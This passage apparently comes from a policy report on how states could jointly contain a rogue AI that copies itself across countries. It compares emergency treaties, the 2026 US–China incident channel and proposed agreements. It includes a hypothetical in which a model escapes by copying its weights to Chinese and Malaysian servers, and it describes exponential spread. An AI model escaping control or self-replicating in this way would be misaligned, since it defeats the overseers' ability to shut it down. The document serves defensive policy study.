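| Nuclear notification | Notify | State responsible for the facility | Nothing; the responsible state must warn them "forthwith" | Arbitration or court, with an opt-out |
| Health regulations | Notify | Affected state; WHO can also follow up other reports | Consider WHO's recommendations; the affected state must notify within 24 hours of its assessment | No penalties |
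| Nuclear assistance | Assist | Any party that needs help | Reply promptly, but they may refuse | Arbitration or court, with an opt-out |
| Space Charter | Assist | Authorised organisation; members can also act on their own | Use their best endeavours, with no fixed deadline | None |
| Intervention Convention | Advance permission | Threatened coastal state | Accept proportionate measures, at once if urgent | Arbitration over excessive measures |
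| IEA oil sharing | Joint physical action | IEA staff, unless members vote it down | Cut consumption and share oil within about 23 days | Binding, but the IEA can't seize oil |

Stopping a rogue AI with copies in many countries would require joint physical action, because people in each country would have to switch off or disconnect machines. States would also need a duty to notify each other, so that governments knew what to look for. Promises to assist would help countries that lacked the engineers to find and remove copies. Advance permission for other states to act would be a fallback if the state where a copy was running couldn't act in time.

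The IEA's procedure would be far too slow to stop a spreading rogue AI. An AI that doubled every three days would grow about sixfold during the eight days allowed for a decision and about 200-fold over the full 23 days. If the committee and board had one hour for each step instead of 48, they could decide within four hours. That would leave little time to check the evidence, so they would need to agree on the threshold and the order of steps beforehand.

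A shutdown also needs more complete participation than an oil release does. Members that release only 90% of the oil they promised still get most of the benefit, but if they switch off only 90% of an AI's copies, the remaining tenth can grow back to the original number in about ten days at the same doubling time. A state that refused to take part could therefore undo much of the others' work, unless the others could keep the AI from spreading back to them.

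The membership would have to be different too. The IEA began as a group of oil importers with a common interest in coping with producers' supply cuts, and neither China nor Russia is a member. Both take part in the Space Charter, but it doesn't oblige them to take physical action against their wishes. None of the five arrangements requires the United States, China and Russia to take physical action together.

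## The US–China channel for AI incidents and proposals for joint shutdown

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement covers only communication, and neither government has promised to switch anything off. By late November, neither had announced what would count as an incident or who would answer a call.

### What the two governments agreed

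During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they gave the talks a name and added the channel for AI incidents.

Each side published its own version. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 25 September. China's State Council published a list of eight points the next day, which also appears as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are nearly identical apart from these details:

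| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel is for | SI incidents | AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than people. Unless the two sides write down a definition, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing incident could therefore argue that the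 agent wasn't superintelligent.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He gave no start date and didn't explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

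Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account doesn't mention the incident channel. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The public accounts of the trip also don't make clear whether the Dialogue held its November exchange.

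The most concrete result was Trump and Xi's agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This appears to extend a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement limits what each government does with its own AI but does not help stop an AI that neither controls.

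### What is still missing

| What an emergency would require | What the governments had published by late November |
|---|---|
| A trigger for sending an alert | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Contacts who answer at any hour | No offices or names |
| Technical staff who can judge the evidence | Nothing |
| A duty on companies to report incidents | Nothing in the agreement |
| A commitment to act on an alert | None |

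Experts who spoke to VOA expected different kinds of incidents to trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An AI copy running quietly on a server it had broken into would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo's test is better for stopping a spreading AI, although it would produce far more alerts, mostly about agents that posed little danger.

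Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within four hours, compared with the 15 days California gives AI developers. But the Chinese rules cover harm to networks and data, so a company could argue that they don't apply to a model behaving strangely on the company's own machines.

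A US–China channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if the two governments hadn't agreed on how to respond to an incident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. A quick admission from one country that the agents were its own would help.

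### An escaped model in China and Malaysia

Suppose an American developer discovers that one of its models has copied its weights to ten servers in China and ten in Malaysia. The servers belong to private companies that don't know the model is there.

The developer has to tell the US government, which has to decide whether 20 copies that have hurt nobody are a serious incident. If it alerts China, it could help officials there find the copies by giving them the servers' addresses and a *hash*, a short number calculated from the weights file. Identical files have identical hashes, so Chinese engineers could recognise the model without receiving it. But changing a single parameter would change the hash, so a search for the original hash would miss the altered copy.

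When the engineers open the servers, they will have a complete copy of a leading American model. The United States would want it deleted at once. China could reasonably want to keep it as evidence, but the copy might also help a Chinese company catch up with its American rivals. American officials who foresaw this might hesitate to send the addresses. The servers' owner might also keep quiet, for example if its machines contained smuggled American chips. The governments have published nothing on who may keep or study the weights.

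China might instead find the copies first. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to send warnings about incidents involving its own models. Under that description, it isn't clear whether China would be expected to report an American model on a Chinese server, although the Americans would urgently need to know.

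Malaysia isn't part of the channel, so the United States would have to contact it separately, and the agreement doesn't require China to pass on the alert. Suppose each country has ten copies, and China removes its copies within hours but Malaysia needs six days. If the remaining copies double every three days, Malaysia's ten will have become 40 by then, and some of the new ones may be in China. That is twice the original total of 20, even though China did everything the United States asked.

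A joint shutdown would require several promises that a notification agreement leaves out. Each country would have to search its own networks and isolate any copies of the AI within a fixed time. The countries would need a shared list of known copies and a way to show one another that they had erased the weights. They would also have to include any other country where a copy turned up.

### Proposals that would go further

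Researchers have proposed agreements with much stronger powers. Most of these proposals were designed to prevent the development of dangerous AI, so they cover stopping a laboratory in more detail than removing copies of an AI from hijacked machines.

An early proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), called for a Multinational AGI Consortium, an internationally governed institution that would do advanced AI research under tight security. The consortium would maintain a kill switch to quickly halt AI development or the use of a model in an emergency. A worldwide cap on the computing power used for training would keep companies from building more powerful systems outside the consortium.

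*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from MIRI with treaty-style articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest training runs, tracked AI chips and monitored their use. Members could take protective measures against any country that pursued banned development, even one outside the coalition. These measures would start with steps such as sanctions and could extend to sabotage or military force.

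*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and suggested a more conventional treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. China was not a founding member of the existing international network, launched in 2024, so the network could not pause Chinese developers' work unless China joined.

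Scientists from China, the United States and other countries made a milder proposal at a meeting in Venice in September 2024. They wanted national AI safety authorities to agree on registering models, reporting incidents, making contingency plans and setting *tripwires*, which are warning signs that require a response.

| Proposal | Members | Trigger | Powers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
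| Miotti and Wasil | States that join the consortium | An emergency | Halt development or use of a model | Would depend on governments with authority over the machines |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the United States and China | Credible evidence of banned development | Restrict training and research, monitor chips | Sanctions, sabotage or force |
| Scholefield and colleagues | States that join the treaty | Audit finds unacceptable risk | Pause development | National institutes and regulators |
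| Venice scientists | National AI safety authorities | Agreed tripwires | Each state carries out its own plan | An international body would see that states adopt the measures |

The MIRI draft sets a strict rule on training but could still miss a running copy. It would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so leaving them unregistered makes sense if the aim is to prevent training. But they have 1,280 GB of memory in total, enough for a trillion-parameter model, so they could run a stolen model immediately.

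A multinational response team would be easier to create than any of these institutions. The European Union already has a version for ordinary cyberattacks. Under its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, the EU can pay private security companies to stand ready to help any member state that asks. A team for rogue AI could include engineers from several countries and several AI developers, who would train together and agree in advance how to handle one another's secrets. In the Malaysian example, the team might shorten the six-day delay considerably. It would still need Malaysia's invitation and a local authority that could order the owners to let it in.

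The Venice proposal fits best with what the United States and China have already agreed. It would add reporting duties and prepared responses but leave each government in control of its own machines. The MIRI coalition could do much more against a state that refused to act, but a strike on a data centre could start a war, and it wouldn't remove copies that had already spread elsewhere.

### A hotline for leaders or a system like disease reporting

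Commentators often compare the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline suits a crisis in which the two leaders control the weapons and need to understand each other's intentions. Neither leader would control a rogue AI, and engineers would probably notice it first.

This is the main argument for copying disease reporting instead. Under the International Health Regulations, each country has an office that can be reached at any time and that reports unusual outbreaks to the World Health Organization, often before anyone knows the cause. A similar system for AI would let a technician in Kuala Lumpur alert every member through one office. The staff would also handle minor incidents regularly, so they would know one another and notice if part of the system stopped working.

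A line between leaders can also fail for political reasons. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might refuse such a call to show anger, or because its officials hadn't agreed on what to say. Routine messages between technical offices would attract less attention and might continue during a dispute. But a government can suspend those too, and technical staff can't order their country's largest cloud companies to shut down. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach both leaders.

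The reasons for starting with the United States and China are mostly practical. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and the two governments are the most likely to mistake a rogue AI for an attack by the other. Two countries can also agree on a threshold faster than 190 can. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy call for regular talks between the two governments in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (IST, 2026).

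A worldwide reporting system also has little chance of American support at present. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A reporting system isn't regulation, but his administration could still object to it on sovereignty grounds, as it did to the amended health regulations.

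The two governments could adopt much of the disease-reporting model without waiting for a worldwide agreement. They could staff the channel with engineers, use it for minor incidents and set a low threshold for alerts. They could also agree to warn any third country where a copy appeared. A warning would let Malaysian officials start looking for the copy on the first day, though it wouldn't oblige Malaysia to act.

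### Why the two governments hold back

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be about as much as the current relationship can support. According to VOA, he argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The Straits Times reports that Chan told AFP an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

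Both governments have treated calls to slow AI development as a trick to benefit the other. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews. Both have since softened their language, but a Chinese official might still suspect that an urgent American request to switch off a data centre was meant to delay a Chinese competitor.

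American policy gives China some grounds for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). American officials are fairly open about this. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

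Companies have secrets to protect as well. Responders would want to know how much memory the escaped model needed, which tools it could use and how it got past its safeguards. A competitor could learn from those answers, and a criminal who knew how the safeguards failed could use that to attack the developer again. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

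These objections are strongest against agreements that would slow development or give foreign officials access to laboratories. They are weaker against a promise to remove an escaped model from hijacked commercial servers, since neither country would give up a lawful project. Rivalry would still make it hard for the country that found a copy to delete a valuable model and convince the other that it hadn't kept the weights.

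## Does needing other states lead governments to agree in advance?

The September channel obliges neither the United States nor China to switch anything off. Governments might still go further, because a state that can't stop an AI alone has a reason to secure other states' help. The argument runs like this:

1. A rogue AI spreads, and the state trying to stop it can't do so alone.
2. Its leaders see that they need other states' help.
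3. They conclude that arranging this help during a crisis takes too long.
4. They accept obligations in advance.

The claim that improvised help comes too slowly has good evidence behind it. The rest of the argument is much shakier.

### Testing the argument

No incident has yet shown that one state can't stop a rogue AI alone. In July, OpenAI's models ran on the company's own machines, and both companies involved were American. Australia should have been told sooner about the intrusion into its Medicare portal, but it didn't have to switch anything off for the United States. The evidence that copies of an AI could spread beyond one state's reach comes from experiments such as Palisade Research's and analysis such as Vermeer's, which are likely to persuade a president less than an actual emergency would.

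For governments to learn this lesson, the emergency would also have to be neither too small nor too large. If the AI made only a few copies in one country, that country's government could remove them alone. If it spread as far as the AI in Vermeer's scenario, governments might not get another chance to prepare. The argument depends on an emergency between these extremes, such as 40 copies in six countries that responders removed after two frightening weeks.

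Leaders may also draw a different lesson from the same event. After the July attack, Lieu said the federal government needed "clear authority" to shut down rogue models, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). WLRN reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack in support of their Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". None of them concluded that the United States needed help from abroad.

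As for speed, participants in RAND's war game and the Dalian exercise wanted channels that already existed, and the IEA's members took 11 days to agree on an oil release despite decades of preparation. Improvised action sometimes works. In early 2009, a new version of the Conficker worm could look for instructions at any of 50,000 new domain names a day, across more than a hundred top-level domains. Security companies, researchers and ICANN got registries around the world to block the names within about a month, without a treaty. But infected machines also passed updates directly to one another, and millions of computers stayed infected. A month would also be far too long against an AI that copies itself.

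Even leaders who accept all this may not accept obligations. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met for seven hours but reached no concrete agreement and scheduled no second meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024). The Americans gave a long presentation on monitoring and transparency, while the Chinese complained about export controls. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the time, later wrote that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). He represented one side, and Chinese officials would presumably say the Americans ignored their main concern.

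Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They derive it from the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify waiting when the harm could be irreversible. If they are right, the duty exists without a new treaty, but it is too general to specify which server an official must disconnect or how soon.

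### Whose action decides the result

How much a state needs others depends on which measure it uses. In economics, a *public good* benefits everyone, including those who didn't help to provide it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Removing a rogue AI from the world would be a public good. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that people's incentives to contribute depend on how their contributions combine, and Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to states.

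A *weakest-link* good depends on whoever contributes least. Polio eradication is an example, because the disease can spread again from one country that fails to eliminate it. A *best-shot* good, such as a missile system to deflect an asteroid, needs only one capable state. An *aggregate-effort* good, such as slowing climate change, depends on states' combined effort. A measure that protects only the state taking it isn't a global public good.

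The table sorts the measures against a rogue AI in this way.

| Measure | Whose action decides the result | Pressure for advance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops a model on its own machines | The developer | Little |
| Domestic shutdown law | The state that passes it, for companies it can reach | Little |
| Cutting power or network links to every data centre with a copy | The least cooperative state with a copy | Strong |
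| Identity checks on cloud customers; registers of AI chips | The least strict state with suitable machines | Strong |
| Off switches in chips | One chipmaking state for the design, but the least cooperative one for coverage | Strong among chipmaking states |
| National internet cut-off | The state itself | Little, unless all the copies are there |
| Partition of the internet, including satellite links | The least cooperative state linked to both sides | Strong |
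| Worldwide BGP or DNS shutdown | The least cooperative state with a major operator | Strong |
| Software that fights the AI | The most capable state | Some, for permission to enter foreign machines |
| Nuclear explosions in space | One nuclear power | Strong, to avoid a nuclear war |
| Reporting an escape | The state that finds out first | Strong |
| Working out how to recognise the AI | The most capable state or company | Little, if it shares the result |

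Some of these measures fit more than one type, depending on the goal. Cutting power to data centres is an aggregate effort if responders only want to slow the AI, since removing most of the copies is enough to do that. It becomes a weakest-link problem if they want to get rid of the AI, since they then have to remove every copy.

States might be expected to cooperate best where everyone's help is essential, because a state that does nothing also spoils the result for itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this idea on people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As the theory predicted, participants relied on others' efforts least under weakest-link rules and most under best-shot rules.

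But a participant who expects someone else to fail has no reason to make an effort, so everyone doing nothing can be as stable as everyone helping. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, groups of 14 to 16 people playing a weakest-link game soon sank to the lowest level of effort, while most pairs who played together repeatedly reached the highest. Governments may behave differently from people in a laboratory, but these results are a reason to start with the United States and China instead of 190 countries. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best stable outcome of such a game is inefficient if participants don't know how burdensome the effort is for one another, and governments certainly wouldn't know this.

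Barrett himself doubts that treaties suit weakest-link goods, because a treaty binds only the states that join and these goods need every state to take part. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) uses the example of defence against bioterrorism. A state that guards its own laboratories gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit and can't count on other states to guard theirs. He therefore expects states to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be preparing to cut the country off from the internet. A government that depends on other states could therefore respond by preparing to manage without them.

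A treaty can push states to join by punishing those that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members. An agreement on rogue AI could similarly reserve advanced chips for members, which would put real pressure on Malaysia but less on China, which makes its own. Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, argues that Barrett's account of Montreal is incomplete because the treaty also had an easier task than the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Cheap substitutes existed for the banned chemicals but not for fossil fuels. On that reasoning, states should agree much sooner to delete copies of the AI from hijacked servers, which requires little sacrifice, than to disconnect their own countries.

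The type of cooperation matters too. Barrett's later work finds that states coordinate fairly easily but struggle to enforce promises they would rather break, according to lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). Deleting escaped copies is mostly a coordination problem, since hardly any state wants a rogue AI on its hospitals' servers. A general halt to AI would need constant enforcement, because each state might prefer that all the others stop while its own companies carry on. People who call a joint shutdown hopeless often have a general halt in mind.

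### If twenty states must all act

Suppose an AI has copies in 20 states, each of which has to remove its copies within a day. If each succeeds with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

At 0.99 each, it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The states in the first case are already very reliable, but on average one of the 20 fails.

An advance agreement could improve the odds by making each state more reliable, through required legal powers, a contact point and regular drills. It could also allow another state to step in, with permission given in advance, if the first failed to act. If this backup worked four times out of five, the chance of clearing each state would rise from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and the chance of clearing all 20 would rise from 0.36 to 0.82. An agreement could also reduce the number of governments that have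 to act. If a few global cloud companies promised to handle the copies in ten of the states and could be relied on completely, the chance of clearing all 20 would rise from 0.36 to 0.60.

A state's decision also depends on how confident it is that the others will act. Suppose acting costs a state $1 billion and saves it $2 billion, but only if the other 19 states also act. If each of them is independently 95% likely to act, the chance that they all do is 38%, so the state can expect to save about $0.75 billion and shouldn't act. If each is 99% likely to act, the chance is 83%, the expected saving is $1.65 billion and the state should act. An agreement could therefore change states' decisions without changing the danger or the cost, but only if they believed the others would keep it.

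The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Barrett writes that participation in a treaty is "rarely an independent decision", and that is surely true of an emergency shutdown, where every government would be watching the others and weighing much the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is convincing nine times out of ten, and each state then acts with a probability of 0.99. When the evidence isn't convincing, the probability is only 0.59. Each state still acts 95% of the time overall, but the chance that all 20 act is now about 0.74, about twice the original figure, because the failures mostly happen together. Shared, convincing evidence could therefore be as useful as a binding promise.

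Correlation can also make joint action less likely. If exactly one state refused every time, and it was equally likely to be any of the 20, each would still be 95% reliable, but the 20 would never all act together. Rivalry could have a similar but milder effect if one government's participation made its rival suspicious.

A rogue AI might also prefer the states least able to remove it. If 19 states each have a 0.99 chance of acting and one has a 0.5 chance, the chance that all act is only 0.41. Raising the weakest state's chance to 0.9 would bring the total to 0.74, whereas making the other 19 certain to act would bring it only to 0.5. A response team for the weakest state might therefore help more than stricter promises from the others. The Montreal Protocol's members did something similar in 1990, when they agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying.

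### What followed other disasters

Four of the five emergency arrangements described earlier followed a disaster. This is weak evidence of how often disasters lead to agreements, because the cases were chosen for having an agreement.

Most research on policy after disasters concerns domestic politics. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes *policy windows*, short periods when change becomes possible and people with a proposal already written have the best chance of getting it adopted. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared American hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that an event changed the political agenda more when organised experts or campaigners were there to use it.

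Nuclear accidents are a fairly close international comparison. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which released little radiation, governments went no further than the IAEA's voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985. Within months of the Chernobyl accident, which contaminated much of Europe, states adopted binding conventions on the same subjects. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed adding stricter rules to the main treaty on nuclear safety. The United States and others objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

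This pattern fits Kingdon's idea, since drafters had text ready in 1986. It also suggests that serious harm across borders affects whether governments agree. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, but nearly all the harm was in India. An international convention on industrial accidents followed only in 1993, and most states never joined it. Cross-border harm isn't enough by itself. WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared, and it expressly denies WHO any power to impose lockdowns or travel bans.

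Computer worms are the nearest comparison, and they have mostly led to technical cooperation. Weeks after the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in November 1988, the US government funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1990, response teams formed an international forum that still exists. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm reached about 150 countries, and a month later NotPetya caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. Governments did not follow these attacks with a treaty on jointly removing such software. A United Nations group of experts on state behaviour in cyberspace broke up in June 2017 without agreeing on a report.

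Part of the reason may be that victims could recover without foreign governments. A researcher in England slowed WannaCry by registering a domain name, and computer owners could install a patch. Western governments also blamed the two attacks on North Korea and Russia, which made those states suspects instead of partners. A rogue AI would be harder to remove with a patch, but governments could easily be just as suspicious of one another.

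### Other responses to the same episode

Barnett and Scher describe four directions that governments could take as AI advances: an international capacity to halt it, an American national project to get ahead and stay ahead, light regulation, and a stand-off in which rivals threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They separate the capacity to halt AI from a decision to use it, and they think building the capacity should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt the danger. That's optimistic, since a capacity to stop a rival's data centres would worry the rival whether or not anyone meant to use it. But the distinction is useful because states could agree to rehearse, exchange contacts and pass compatible laws without first agreeing on when to order a shutdown.

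After an episode that crossed borders, this kind of preparation would have to compete with several national responses.

A *national cut-off* is attractive because no other government can veto it. Russia and Iran have already built much of what they would need for one. A cut-off would leave the AI running elsewhere, but it would let a leader promise protection immediately.

Domestic law is easier to put in place than an international agreement and is usually the natural first step. It can also be part of such an agreement, as it was for the IEA's members. But legislators may pass a shutdown law and regard the problem as solved.

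*Unilateral weapons* appeal mainly to the most capable states. Vermeer's doubts about them are convincing, but a government could fund a programme without expecting it to succeed, especially one for counter-software, which its intelligence agencies could also use for other purposes. If the United States did this, other states might rely on it to deal with the AI, or fear its other uses for the software. Either reaction would make them less interested in a joint arrangement.

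*No change* is also a serious possibility. In September, with one week left before the House's election break, Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN. If an episode ends without deaths, lawmakers soon turn to other business.

A moderate episode seems most likely to lead to domestic laws and better alerts, because neither requires many resources or much trust between governments. Governments would probably promise to remove escaped copies within a fixed time only after an episode in which one government asked another to remove copies and the response came too late.

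### The order of events in 2026

The events of 2026 seem at first to fit the idea that governments try domestic measures and then discover that they need one another. The Kill Switch Act came soon after the July attack, and the US–China channel followed in September.

A fuller list of dates makes the story less tidy:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser |
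| Mid-May | Trump and Xi agree that their governments will hold talks on AI |
| June | Trump signs an order on security checks before the release of advanced models |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 25 September | The White House announces the incident channel |

The two governments had agreed to talk nearly two months before the attack, as Xinhua reported at the time. Tech Times credits Mythos Preview with putting AI safety on the agenda in May, so a demonstration of a model's abilities may have mattered more than any accident. The June order described in Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* also came before the attack. Even the Kill Switch Act had a draft dated 13 July, and Lieu named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as another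 reason for it.

More capable models could have caused each of these events separately, by making accidents more likely, worrying legislators and giving Trump and Xi something to discuss. The timing is also weak evidence because the two presidents had planned four meetings for 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so almost anything that happened that year would have had a summit soon after it. Governments also like to have something to announce at each summit.

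National action did not clearly come first either. A single member of Congress can introduce a bill, but a bilateral agreement needs two governments. By early December, the two governments had already agreed on the channel, while Congress had passed none of the shutdown bills.

The May agreement covered only talks, and the September one added a channel for incidents, which is the best evidence that the July attack made a difference. But the idea was already under discussion before the May summit, when a White House official said the form of any channel was still undecided. The stated purpose of the talks also differs from what we would expect if governments were agreeing because they needed each other. Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which a government can want without believing that it needs the other's help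 to switch off an AI. A request for help in removing copies of an AI in either side's negotiating papers would be much stronger evidence than the dates.
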